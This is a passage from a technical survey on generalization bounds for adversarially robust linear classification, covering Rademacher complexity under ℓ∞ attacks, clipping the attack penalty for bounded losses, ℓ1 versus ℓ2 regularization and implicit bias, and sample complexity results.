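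For attacks in other norms, the attack size must also be scaled with the dimension d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the size of an ℓr attack like d^(1/r), so that the typical change per pixel stays constant. With ℓ2 weights, the term due to an ℓ2 attack then grows like √d, as it does for an ℓ∞ attack.

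## Whether the dimension term survives a bounded loss

The lower bound of Yin and colleagues applies to the complexity of the robust scores, but the generalization theorem uses the complexity of the losses. The contraction inequality gives only an upper bound on the loss complexity in terms of the score complexity, and the loss complexity can be far smaller.

In the earlier sample of one example, with x = 0.5, label +1, W = 1 and ε = 1, the attack raises the complexity of the scores from 0.5 to 0.75. With a ramp loss with γ = 0.5, however, the attack lowers the complexity of the losses from 0.5 to 0. The losses range from 0 to 1 without the attack, but under it the robust score 0.5w − |w| is never positive, so every classifier has loss 1.

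The same can happen with larger samples. If all inputs are zero, the scores have complexity T, which for p > 1 grows without limit as d grows, but every ramp loss is 1, so the losses again have complexity 0. Therefore, no lower bound proportional to εWd^(1/q)/√n can hold for the ramp losses of every sample.

### What the lower bound implies about the gap

Yin and colleagues justify using Rademacher complexity by calling it "a tight bound for the rate of uniform convergence of a loss function class". Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between true and training loss, over the whole class, shrinks as n grows. Yin and colleagues acknowledge, when comparing their work with Khim and Loh's, that their lower bound is for complexity rather than generalization. But directly after the theorem they conclude that uniform convergence is at least as hard with an attack as without one.

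That conclusion does not follow for bounded losses. In the dense data from the earlier numerical example, the attack is larger than every feature, so all ramp losses are 1 and no classifier has a gap, although some do without the attack. Awasthi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their lower bound, writing that a weight norm with p outside the range from 1 to r* necessarily brings a dimension-dependent penalty, which is true of the scores.

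*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) makes the corresponding distinction for the 0-or-1 loss, where the VC dimension of the robust losses controls uniform convergence. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples on which a class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Even if uniform convergence fails, the problem might still be learnable by a rule other than minimizing the training loss.

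T is the complexity of a class of constant functions, and a constant function has the same average on training data as on new data. For a fixed w, the attack lowers the average score by the penalty ε‖w‖_1 on both, so the difference between the two averages stays the same. The penalty can change the gap in the loss only because the loss is not linear in the score. The converse to the generalization theorem in the introduction subtracts 1/√n because constant losses between 0 and 1 have a complexity of about 0.4/√n but no gap.

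### Clipping the penalty

Yin et al. and Awasthi et al. apply the contraction inequality directly to the robust scores. For the ramp loss, we can shrink the scores first without changing any loss, which gives a smaller bound.

Suppose that ‖x_i‖_q ≤ B for every training example. By Hölder's inequality, no classifier with ‖w‖_p ≤ W has an unattacked score above WB. If ε‖w‖_1 is at least WB, every robust score is therefore at or below 0, and every loss is 1. Now replace the penalty ε‖w‖_1 by

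min(ε‖w‖_1, WB).

Classifiers with a penalty below WB keep their scores. For the others, the new score is y⟨w,x⟩ − WB, which is still at or below 0, so the loss is still 1. The old and new scores therefore give the same losses on the sample.

The contraction inequality applies to the clipped scores just as well as to the original ones. The earlier proof of the upper bound then carries over, with the largest clipped penalty, W · min(εd^(1/q), B), in place of εWd^(1/q). This gives

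complexity of the losses ≤ (1/γ) · [R_S + W · min(εd^(1/q), B)/(2√n)].

Only the training inputs need to satisfy the norm bound, because the empirical complexity depends only on losses on the sample. For an ℓr-norm attack, the factor m replaces d^(1/q).

The attack's term now grows with d only until d reaches (B/ε)^q, after which it stays at WB/(2√n). For every p, this is at most half of the standard upper bounds from the introduction. The attack can therefore raise those bounds by at most 50%, however strong it is and however many features there are.

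The attack subtracts only one number from each classifier's scores, a penalty c that is the same for all examples. The robust scores therefore belong to the class of functions y⟨w,x⟩ − c with ‖w‖_p ≤ W and c ≥ 0. One extra parameter can add a lot of complexity only if it takes very large values, but the ramp loss is the same for all large c.

### Weights too dense to matter

A classifier with ε‖w‖_1 ≥ B‖w‖_p fails under attack on every input of norm at most B, whether or not the input is in the training set, so it has no generalization gap. It has the same loss as w = 0 on all these inputs, so we could remove it from the class.

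With p = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this happens when the ℓ1 norm is at least ten times the ℓ2 norm, as it is for equal weights on 100 or more features. The remaining classifiers satisfy ‖w‖_1 < 10W. In effect, the ramp loss imposes the ℓ1 constraint that Yin and colleagues recommend.

In the example with n = 1,000, W = 1 and 78,400 features, ε√d is 28, and clipping replaces it by 1. The attack's term falls from 0.44 to 0.016. Adding the standard bound of 0.032, the total falls from 0.47 to 0.047. With γ = 1, its contribution to the bound on the error rate under attack falls from 0.95 to 0.095.

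The lower bound of 0.31 on the complexity of the scores still holds for every such sample. It is more than six times the new upper bound for the losses, so in this example, applying the contraction inequality to the unclipped scores overestimates the complexity of the losses by at least that factor.

The cap B may depend on d. If the features' root mean square size stays at s as d grows, then for p = 2, B is s√d and the attack's term is W√d · min(ε, s)/(2√n). Clipping then lowers this term only if ε > s, and the bound still grows with d.

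### The robust margin

A small gap is useful only for a classifier with a low training loss. Dense weights that barely withstand the attack have a small robust margin, so keeping their training loss low requires a small γ, which makes the factor 1/γ in the bound large.

The table shows the best case for k equal weights with ‖w‖_2 = 1. The robust margin is at most 1 − 0.1√k, and we assume every training example attains it. The last column is the full bound on the error rate under attack for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, including 0.13 for the confidence term.

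| Non-zero weights | ‖w‖_1 | Largest robust margin | Complexity part of the bound | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 81 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | above 1 |

None of these figures depends on d once d is at least 100. But if the best available classifiers get denser as d grows, their robust margin γ shrinks and learning them takes more examples. The clipped bound can therefore still depend on d through γ, so it does not contradict results showing that some robust problems need more data in higher dimension.

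*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) also accounts for the attack through the loss, using a surrogate loss to bound the robust error. The resulting sample sizes match the non-adversarial ones up to a constant. A stronger attack reduces the weight on the Rademacher complexity but makes the surrogate a looser approximation to the target loss.

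### Other losses

Clipping the penalty leaves the ramp loss unchanged because that loss is constant for scores at or below 0. Some bounded losses, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^s) for a score s, only level off gradually. For these we can clip the penalty at WB + ½ log n instead. Every affected score is then at most −½ log n both before and after clipping, and at such scores the sigmoid loss is within 1/√n of its limit. Clipping therefore changes each loss, and hence the complexity, by at most 1/√n. In the example with 78,400 features, the cap rises from 1 to about 4.5, still well below 28.

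The argument fails for unbounded losses. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), keeps growing as the score falls, so a larger penalty always produces a larger loss. If all inputs are zero, the complexity of the logistic losses is between T/2 and T, and the factor d^(1/q) remains.

Even so, this complexity does not imply a large gap. With zero inputs, each classifier has the same loss on every example, so its training and test losses are equal. The hinge loss, which is also unbounded, shows that the gap can be unaffected by the attack for nonzero inputs too. Once ε‖w‖_1 is at least WB, the hinge loss on every input of norm at most B is 1 + ε‖w‖_1 − y⟨w,x⟩. The first two terms don't depend on the data, so they cancel from the gap, leaving only the gap in the average unattacked score. For very dense weights, a stronger attack therefore raises the training and test losses equally. The logistic loss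 behaves almost the same way because it is nearly linear for very negative scores. A bound for these losses needs to subtract the penalty ε‖w‖_1 before measuring complexity.

### Covering the losses directly

Several papers use covering numbers to avoid the step from scores to losses. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in a class to a given accuracy. If few functions suffice, the class has low Rademacher complexity. In principle this approach can take advantage of a bounded loss, but for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, the published bounds depend more strongly on d than the bound for scores does.

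Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, use boundedness in a way that resembles clipping. They bound the attacked loss by the worst average loss over all data distributions within distance ε of the original. By duality, this worst average equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε plus the average of the highest value the attacker can achieve for the loss minus λ times the distance moved. Both terms are non-negative. If the loss never exceeds M, the worst average is also at most M, so λε is at most M at the best λ. This limits how much a large attack directly adds to their risk bound, although the bound also depends on the covering number of the losses.

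Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, give a method for general models and attacks. They replace the set of permitted perturbations by a finite grid, fine enough that moving to the nearest grid point hardly changes any loss. Each training example then becomes many unattacked examples, one for each grid point, and standard covering bounds apply to the enlarged sample. For linear classifiers with ℓ2-bounded weights and inputs, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the result is a term of order

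W√d · (B + ε√d)/(γ√n).

For fixed ε this grows in proportion to d. Mustafa and colleagues trace the two factors of √d to different causes. The one inside the parentheses comes from the mismatch between the ℓ∞ norm of the attack and the ℓ2 norm of the inputs. The one in front appears because the bound contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of points in the grid over a d-dimensional box, and that number is exponential in d.

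Mustafa and colleagues explain that the second factor is avoidable for linear classifiers because the attacker's best perturbation has a closed form. The single term ε‖w‖_1 then replaces a grid that would have to represent every perturbation.

In return, their bound depends only logarithmically on the number of classes K. They recommend the earlier bounds when K is below √d, which is the right threshold for a bound proportional to K√d, such as the one they attribute to Khim and Loh. The multi-class bound of Yin and colleagues is proportional to K^(3/2)√d, so it is smaller than theirs only when K is below d^(1/3), ignoring constants. For 784 features, the thresholds are 28 and about 9.

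The grid also works for attacks with no simple formula. Mustafa and colleagues consider an attacker who rotates or shears an image. A 2 × 2 matrix describes the transformation, so the grid has only four dimensions, and for linear classifiers d appears only inside logarithms. Their analysis assumes that the transformation preserves the norm of the image. This is roughly true of rotations and shears, but zooming in on a bright region can increase the norm.

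They also prove a bound for smooth losses that decreases like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training loss under attack is zero. This bound roughly squares the complexity term, so it helps only when n is large enough to make that term small.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, obtain a bound of the same order for linear classifiers with the ramp loss. In their attack model, a regularizer spreads the perturbation over the permitted box instead of concentrating it on the single worst point. They note that their bound has an extra factor of order d compared with a known lower bound, and say a tighter analysis would be desirable.

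*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removes the grid over perturbations by constructing one finite set of weights that approximates the whole class whichever perturbations the attacker chooses. Its bound for neural networks matches a standard one, except that B is replaced by the largest norm of an attacked input, which can be as large as B + ε√d. For a single linear layer with ‖w‖_1 ≤ M, the bound is of order M(B + ε√d)/(γ√n) up to logarithms. If we know only that ‖w‖_2 ≤ W, M is W√d and the bound again grows in proportion to d.

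Xiao and colleagues say the larger norm is necessary under attack and cite Yin and colleagues for the reason. However, the lower bound of Yin and colleagues applies to scores, while the losses of Xiao and colleagues lie between 0 and 1. For linear classifiers with the ramp loss, the clipped bound holds without the larger norm. Xiao and colleagues also say that the effect of d is minimal and that rescaling the norms can mitigate it. In the example with 78,400 features, the largest norm rises from 1 to 29.

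A grid over the weights, like the one Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use, gives a bound of order √(d/n) here, up to logarithmic factors, which is smaller than the bound from a grid over the perturbations.

The table compares these bounds on the complexity of the ramp losses for p = 2, n = 1,000, W = B = γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The last two rows omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Growth with d | 784 features | 78,400 features |
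|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the robust scores | √d | 0.076 | 0.47 |
| Contraction after clipping | none above d = 100 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Grid over the weights | √d | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| Mustafa and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues | d | 3.4 | 257 |

Losses between 0 and 1 never have a complexity above 1/2, so the last two rows give no information at these sample sizes.

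## Sparse and dense problems under ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization

Every bound so far takes W as given. But if the only good classifiers are dense, W has to grow with d, which brings back the dimension-dependent factor that setting p = 1 removes. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, by Tsilivis, Frank, Srebro and Kempe, compares ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization with W chosen to fit the problem.

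### A bound in terms of the true classifier

Suppose some weight vector w* has a robust score of at least 1 on every possible example. If its robust scores are only known to exceed some smaller positive number, we can scale w* up until they are all at least 1, without changing its predictions.

Among all weights with robust scores of at least 1 on the n training examples, let training pick the one with the smallest ℓp norm. Since w* is a candidate, the chosen classifier has norm at most ‖w*‖_p and lies in the class with W = ‖w*‖_p. Its training loss is zero for a ramp of width γ = 1, so the generalization theorem bounds its error under attack by 2R_adv plus the confidence term. Let B_∞ and B_2 be the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the training inputs. Inserting the upper bounds on R_adv, Tsilivis and colleagues obtain an error of order

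- ‖w*‖_1 · (B_∞√(log d) + ε)/√n for p = 1,
- ‖w*‖_2 · (B_2 + ε√d)/√n for p = 2,

again plus the confidence term. Their statement of the result leaves out the condition that the robust scores of w* are at least 1, but their proof uses it. Without the condition the bound would be false, because dividing w* by 1,000 would make the complexity part 1,000 times smaller without changing the classifier.

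The attack's term for p = 2 is √d‖w*‖_2/‖w*‖_1 times the term for p = 1. This factor is at least 1. It equals 1 when all the weights of w* have the same size, and √(d/k) when w* has k non-zero weights of equal size. So ℓ2 regularization has a dimension penalty relative to ℓ1 only when w* is sparse.

### The four cases

Whether ℓ1 or ℓ2 has the smaller total also depends on the inputs, because each bound uses a different norm of the inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues distinguish four cases, with w* and the inputs each either sparse or dense. The table shows the upper bounds on R_adv from earlier sections, multiplied by √n, for each case with d = 10,000, k = 100 and every non-zero entry of these vectors equal to 1 or −1.

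| w* | Inputs | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | 44,500 + 5,000ε | 10,000 + 5,000ε |
| sparse | dense | 445 + 50ε | 1,000 + 500ε |
| dense | sparse | 44,500 + 5,000ε | 1,000 + 5,000ε |
| sparse | sparse | 445 + 50ε | 100 + 500ε |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because we still have to rescale w* to bring the smallest robust score to 1. Rescaling multiplies both entries in a row by the same factor, but the factor differs between rows.

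When both are dense, the bounds differ only by the logarithmic factor in the standard part, which is 4.45 here. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore expected ℓ2 to do slightly better without an attack, and ℓ1 and ℓ2 to perform about equally under a strong one.

With a sparse w* and dense inputs, ℓ1 regularization gives the smaller bound even without an attack, and the attack widens the difference. Suppose the label agrees with at least 90 of the 100 relevant features on every example. The scores of w* are then at least 80, and an attack of size 0.1 lowers them by 10. Dividing w* by 70 makes the scores under attack at least 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error under attack is 17% for ℓ1 and 34% for ℓ2.

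With a dense w* and sparse inputs, ℓ1 does much worse than ℓ2. The ℓ1 class needs W = 10,000 to contain w*, so it also contains classifiers that put all of this weight on a single feature and have a score of 10,000 on any input where that feature is 1. The ℓ2 class needs only W = 100, and its classifiers' scores never exceed 100 · 10 = 1,000. The bound for p = 1 uses an input's largest coordinate, so it doesn't shrink when most coordinates are zero.

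An attack does not help ℓ1 here, because it adds the same term to both bounds. That term is also small whenever w* can solve the problem. No score of w* exceeds 100, and an attack lowers each score by 10,000ε, so w* can solve the problem only if ε is below 0.01, which keeps the attack's term below 50.

### Sparse weights on sparse inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues identify the last row of the table as the clearest example of how robustness makes generalization harder. Without an attack, the ℓ2 bound is smaller, but only by the logarithmic factor. Under attack, the ℓ2 bound gains a term that grows with d, while the ℓ1 bound hardly changes. For the values in the table, the ℓ1 bound is smaller once ε exceeds 0.77. With a million features and the same k, the threshold is 0.09.

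This reversal depends on applying the contraction inequality to unclipped scores. The bound uses the ramp loss, so we can replace ε√d with min(ε√d, B_2), as in the previous section. Sparse inputs have a small norm, here B_2 = 10, so the attack's term for p = 2 is at most 50. The total for p = 2 is therefore at most 150 for every ε and d, below the 445 for p = 1.

The ℓ2 penalty also disappears if the same 100 features are non-zero in every input. The other features are then always zero, like the black border around the MNIST images, so the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm puts no weight on them. Counting only the 100 active features reduces the attack's term for p = 2 to 50ε, the same as for p = 1.

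Clipping does not affect the comparison when w* is sparse and the inputs are dense, because B_2 then equals √d and the clipped and unclipped terms agree for every ε up to 1. The case for ℓ1 regularization is therefore much firmer when the inputs are dense.

### How training chooses a norm

The bounds above assume that training minimizes the norm of the weights. Often people run an optimizer on the attacked loss with no constraint or penalty on the weights. The optimizer still tends to find weights that are small in some norm, a tendency known as implicit bias.

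The training data are robustly separable if some w has a positive robust score on every example. Scaling up such a w drives the logistic or exponential loss towards zero, so no finite w minimizes the loss. The weights keep growing during training, and only the direction they converge to matters.

Tsilivis and colleagues find this direction for steepest descent, a family of methods with one member for each ℓp norm. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given ℓp step length. For p = 2 this is gradient descent, and for p = 1 it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative. They prove that, for the loss Σexp(−robust score) and infinitesimal steps, the robust margin of w/‖w‖_p converges to its largest possible value from any starting point.

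To prove this, let μ be the largest robust margin that weights of ℓp norm 1 can have on the training set. Moving in the direction of those weights raises every robust score by at least μ per unit of length, because the penalty ε‖w‖_1 grows by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the change. The loss L therefore shrinks at a relative rate of at least μ, and steepest descent shrinks it at least as fast. So log(1/L) grows by at least μ times the length of the path, which is at least the distance from the start. Every term in the loss is at most L, so the smallest robust score is at least log(1/L). The smallest robust score divided by ‖w‖_p cannot exceed μ, so it approaches μ as the weights grow.

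Maximizing the robust margin over weights with ‖w‖_p = 1 is equivalent to minimizing ‖w‖_p over weights whose robust scores are at least 1. So gradient descent converges toward the classifier that the p = 2 bound applies to, and coordinate descent converges toward the one for the p = 1 bound.

The limit of steepest descent also minimizes ‖w‖_p + λ‖w‖_1 among weights whose scores on the unattacked data are at least 1, for some λ that increases with ε. A stronger ℓ∞ attack therefore biases even gradient descent towards weights with a small ℓ1 norm. Let ε* be the ℓ1 margin of the training set, which is the largest attack that a linear classifier can withstand on it. As ε approaches ε*, only classifiers whose ℓ1 margin is close to ε* still separate the attacked data, so the choice of optimizer stops mattering.

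In practice, training steps are not infinitesimal. Li and colleagues proved the result for gradient descent in 2020, but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially in √d. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove it for the logistic loss with any constant step size. After t steps, the direction differs from its limit by an amount of order log log t/log t. They also give a training set with two features and two examples on which the difference, divided by this rate, tends to 1. The rate is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after 10^12, so a classifier trained for a realistic time can be far from the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

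High dimension can also slow down training. Feng and Paudice construct a training set with a single example. Its first feature is 2, and its many other features are much smaller than ε. The best robust classifier ignores the small features. But gradient descent keeps overshooting zero on all of their weights at once, and the resulting ℓ1 penalty can outweigh the progress on the first feature. For any ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they can choose the number of small features so that, for every step size, the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε. The construction uses 16T⁴ small features, or 16 trillion for a thousand steps. Such a data set is not typical, but it rules out a guarantee for all data sets.

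Other optimizers can favor norms with worse dimension dependence than ℓ2. Sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, is steepest descent with respect to the ℓ∞ norm, for which the dimension factor under an ℓ∞ attack is d instead of √d. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reviews similar results for Adam in training without attacks. Adam tends toward the largest margin for weights of fixed ℓ2 norm when its update rule includes the usual small stability constant, and for weights of fixed ℓ∞ norm when it doesn't.

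### Diagonal linear networks

Rewriting the same classifiers with different parameters can also change the norm. A diagonal linear network computes ⟨w,x⟩ with

w_j = a_j² − b_j²,

and training adjusts the numbers a_j and b_j instead of w_j. Every linear classifier has this form, so the class stays the same. The cheapest way to produce a given w_j, in terms of a_j² + b_j², is to set one of the two numbers to √|w_j| and the other to zero, at a cost of |w_j|. The smallest squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters that produce w is therefore ‖w‖_1. If gradient descent favours parameters with a small ℓ2 norm, it favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm.

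Tsilivis and colleagues prove part of this for robust training. They show that if gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps and the attacked loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing their ℓ2 norm, subject to robust scores of at least 1. The minimum of this problem corresponds to the smallest ℓ1 norm of w. They do not prove that training reaches this minimum, but they expect that existing techniques can be extended to prove it for robustly separable data.

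The distinction matters because the squares make the problem non-convex. For a single example x = (1, 2) with label +1 and an attack of size 0.5, the smallest ℓ1 norm that gives a robust score of 1 is 2/3, with all the weight on the second feature. Putting all the weight on the first feature requires a norm of 2, but this solution also satisfies the first-order conditions. When a_2 and b_2 are both zero, a tiny change to either has no first-order effect on w_2, so the conditions can hold even though using the second feature would give a smaller norm.

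Recent results go further, but only for training without attacks. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) gives sharp upper and lower bounds on how far a deep diagonal network ends up from the smallest-ℓ1-norm solution, depending on the size of its initial weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves convergence to the minimum of a modified ℓ1 norm when the initial weights are infinitesimally small. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, replace the infinitesimal steps of gradient flow with those of gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and relate the limit to a weighted ℓ1 norm.

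### Simulations with 512 features

Tsilivis and colleagues tested their predictions on synthetic data with d = 512. They generated a w* with either 512 non-zero weights or about 4, labelled inputs by the sign of ⟨w*,x⟩, and trained on between 64 and 1,024 examples. They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network, and stopped all three at the same training loss.

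Coordinate descent, run without an attack for up to 100,000 steps, first gave an estimate of ε* for each training set. The classifiers were then trained with ε set to a fraction of ε*, such as a quarter, to make sure that a robust classifier existed. In nearly all runs they reached 100% accuracy under attack on the training data, so the robust generalization gap equals the test error under attack. The curves compare the three methods fairly at each n, but they do not show how the gap changes with n for a fixed attack, because ε* is different for each training set.

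With a 4-sparse w* and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalized better than gradient descent even without an attack. Their advantage grew when training and testing used ε = ε*/4. Gradient descent could remain the best method even under attack when w* was dense and the inputs were sparse. Both results are consistent with the bounds.

When both were dense, the three methods generalized about equally well without an attack. Under attack, gradient descent fell behind the other two by more than 20 percentage points on small training sets. The bounds did not predict this, since their attack term is the same for both norms and their standard term is larger for ℓ1.

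This is probably because the bounds use the norm of w*, while a classifier trained on few examples can differ greatly from w*. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm while keeping robust scores at least 1 is a linear program with one constraint per example, so with n examples some solution has at most n non-zero weights. With 64 examples, that solution uses at most 64 of the 512 features, even if w* uses all of them. Its ℓ1 norm is then at most √64 = 8 times its ℓ2 norm, whereas the ratio for dense weights can be as high as √512 ≈ 22.6. Relative to the ℓ2 norm of the weights, an attack of the same size therefore does less damage to this solution than it can do to a dense one.

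The advantage of coordinate descent over gradient descent, averaged over training set sizes, grew as ε rose from zero to ε*/4. For larger ε the two methods became more alike, as the theory of the limit at ε* implies. After training on dense data with ε = ε*/2, coordinate descent had a smaller gap than gradient descent under attack but a larger gap on unattacked test data.

### Gaussian data with n/d fixed

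Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact values instead of bounds, but for a more specific kind of data. The features are independent standard normal variables, and a vector w* with independent random weights determines the labels, possibly with noise. The classifier minimizes the attacked logistic loss plus λ‖w‖_p^p. n and d go to infinity while n/d stays fixed.

In this limit, the errors of the trained classifier converge to fixed numbers. Under ℓ∞ attacks, they depend on w only through its inner product with w*, its squared ℓ2 norm and its ℓ1 norm, each divided by d. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the limits of these three quantities satisfy a system of eight equations, which they solve numerically. They can therefore compute the test error without training a classifier, and they compare the results with training runs at d = 1,000.

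They split the error under attack into two parts. The ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the attacker can flip. Without label noise, the ordinary error is θ/π, where θ is the angle between w and w*. The attacker can flip a correctly classified input if |⟨w,x⟩| is at most ε‖w‖_1. Since ⟨w,x⟩ is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖w‖_2, the boundary error depends only on θ and the ratio

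a = ε‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2.

It equals 2∫₀ᵃ Φ(t cot θ)φ(t)dt, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its distribution function. The factor φ(t) describes how often a score of size t occurs, and Φ(t cot θ) is the probability that a classifier with such a score is right.

The table applies these formulas to two classifiers for ε = 0.1, when w* has 512 weights of equal size.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | a | Error under attack |
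|---|---|---|---|
| 512 weights of equal size, 384 with the correct sign | 33% | 2.26 | 98% |
| 20 weights of equal size, all with the correct sign | 44% | 0.45 | 62% |

The sparse classifier is further from w* and makes more errors on unperturbed inputs, but the attacker can flip far fewer of its correct predictions. The simulations with dense data show the same trade-off.

For a fixed ε and dense weights, a grows like √d, so in the limit the attacker could flip every input. Vilucchio and colleagues avoid this by letting ε shrink like 1/√d. (An assumption in their main text inverts this scaling, but the appendix derivation gives 1/√d.) Their reported ε values are the attack size multiplied by √d, so a value of 0.2 means that each feature moves by about 0.006 when d = 1,000. This scaling cancels the dimension factor, so the results compare regularizers at a given attack strength but cannot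 show whether robust learning gets harder as d grows.

ℓ1 regularization beats ℓ2 when there are few examples per feature and the attack is strong, with λ tuned separately for each regularizer. As n/d goes to zero, the boundary error goes to zero for ℓ1 regularization but not for ℓ2 or ℓ3, while the ordinary error approaches the error of guessing. Vilucchio and colleagues explain this by assuming that the three quantities follow power laws in n/d. They estimated the exponents from numerical solutions, so their explanation is not a proof.

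For n = d and no label noise, they also computed the error under attack for a range of exponents p. Without an attack, p = 2 is best. As ε grows, the best exponent moves smoothly from 2 to 1, so the best regularizer for attacks of moderate strength is between ℓ2 and ℓ1. With ℓ2 and ℓ3/2 attacks, the best exponent likewise approaches the dual exponent of the attack norm as ε increases.

The Rademacher bounds do not show this transition. Suppose all the entries of w* and the inputs have size 1. For p between 1 and 2, we need W = d^(1/p), and the attack's term is εd^(1/p)d^(1/q)/(2√n) = εd/(2√n), the same for every p. The standard part is d√((q−1)/n), which is smallest at p = 2. The bound is therefore smallest for ℓ2 at every ε, even though ℓ1 does better under strong attacks in the exact calculation.

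### Attacked linear regression

In linear regression the labels y are arbitrary numbers and the loss is the squared error. An ℓ∞ attack can always increase the distance between prediction and label by ε‖w‖_1, so the attacked loss is

(|y − ⟨w,x⟩| + ε‖w‖_1)².

Scaling up the weights no longer drives this loss to zero, and the attack acts as an explicit ℓ1 penalty. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) therefore presents adversarial training as an alternative to the Lasso. The Lasso is the standard method for sparse regression and adds a multiple of ‖w‖_1 to the squared error.

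Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, generalize adversarial training by letting the attacker use a different perturbation size ε_i on each example, as long as a power mean of these sizes is at most ε. If the mean is the maximum, every example gets the full ε, and the method is ordinary adversarial training. If it is the root mean square, the method is the square-root Lasso, which minimizes the root of the mean squared error plus ε‖w‖_1.

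When there are more features than examples and ε is small enough, all these methods fit the training data exactly and choose the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In separable classification, by contrast, gradient descent under a very weak attack tends to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Stefansson and colleagues also bound the average squared difference between the predictions of the trained weights and those of the true weights w* on the training inputs. For a suitable ε, the bound is of order 1/√n in general, and 1/n if w* is sparse and the features satisfy a condition that limits how strongly they depend on each other. For adversarial training itself, Xie and Huo (2024) had already proved a rate of k log d/n for k-sparse w* in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*. No method can improve this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

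The suitable ε is of order B_∞√(log d/n) and does not depend on the noise level of the labels, because it has to exceed a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both proportional to that level. The ordinary Lasso, by contrast, requires knowing the noise level to set the penalty correctly.

In these theorems, ε is a tuning parameter that shrinks as n grows, and the error is measured on unattacked inputs. The theorems support ℓ∞ adversarial training as a way to find sparse models but do not bound the error under an attack of fixed size. The general 1/√n bound is also proportional to ‖w*‖_1 when the noise dominates, so for a dense w* with weights of size 1 it contains a factor of d, like the p = 1 bound for classification.

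## How many examples robust linear classification needs

The complexity bounds show how many examples are enough to keep the robust generalization gap small for every classifier in the class, but a good learner may need far fewer. Direct results on the number of examples needed vary with their assumptions about the data.

### VC dimension under attack

Without an attack, the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn from arbitrary data are both linear in the VC dimension, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples on which a class of classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers.

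The VC dimension of linear classifiers is d, or d + 1 with a bias term. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) prove in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that an ℓr attack of any size leaves this dimension unchanged.

The proof is short for ℓ∞ attacks and classifiers without a bias. Once we rescale a non-zero w to ‖w‖_1 = 1, it classifies example i correctly under attack exactly when its score s_i = y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ is above ε. Suppose there are more than d examples. The score vector s is linear in w, so the possible score vectors span at most d dimensions, and some non-zero vector g is orthogonal to all of them. Choose the sign of g so that Σg_i ≥ 0, so at least one g_i is positive. If some w classified examples correctly under attack exactly where g_i is positive, no term g_i(s_i − ε) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But the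 terms add up to −εΣg_i, which is at most zero, so no w produces this pattern.

The argument relies on linearity. Cullina and colleagues also construct a class of classifiers on a d-dimensional integer grid, each of which labels a single point +1. The class has VC dimension 1 without an attack and at least d under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1.

For linear classifiers, minimizing the training error under attack therefore comes with the usual guarantee. If the number of training examples n exceeds a constant times (d log(d/η) + log(1/δ))/η², then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned classifier's error under attack is within η of the best linear classifier's.

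This is consistent with a norm-based bound that grows with d under attack. Even without an attack, the VC bound on the gap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. For p = 2, the attack's term in the norm-based bound on the error rate is εW√d/(γ√n), or √(d/n) times εW/γ. Without an attack, the norm-based bound can be independent of d because it depends on the margin, which the VC dimension does not. An attack can remove that advantage, but it cannot raise the number of examples needed above order d, which linear classification already needs for data without a margin.

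### Bagging robust classifiers

The best general rate now comes from Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The theorem covers any class and any sets of permitted perturbations, provided that some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. If the ordinary VC dimension is d, the error under attack is at most of order

(d + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The previous general bound on the number of examples was exponential in the VC dimension.

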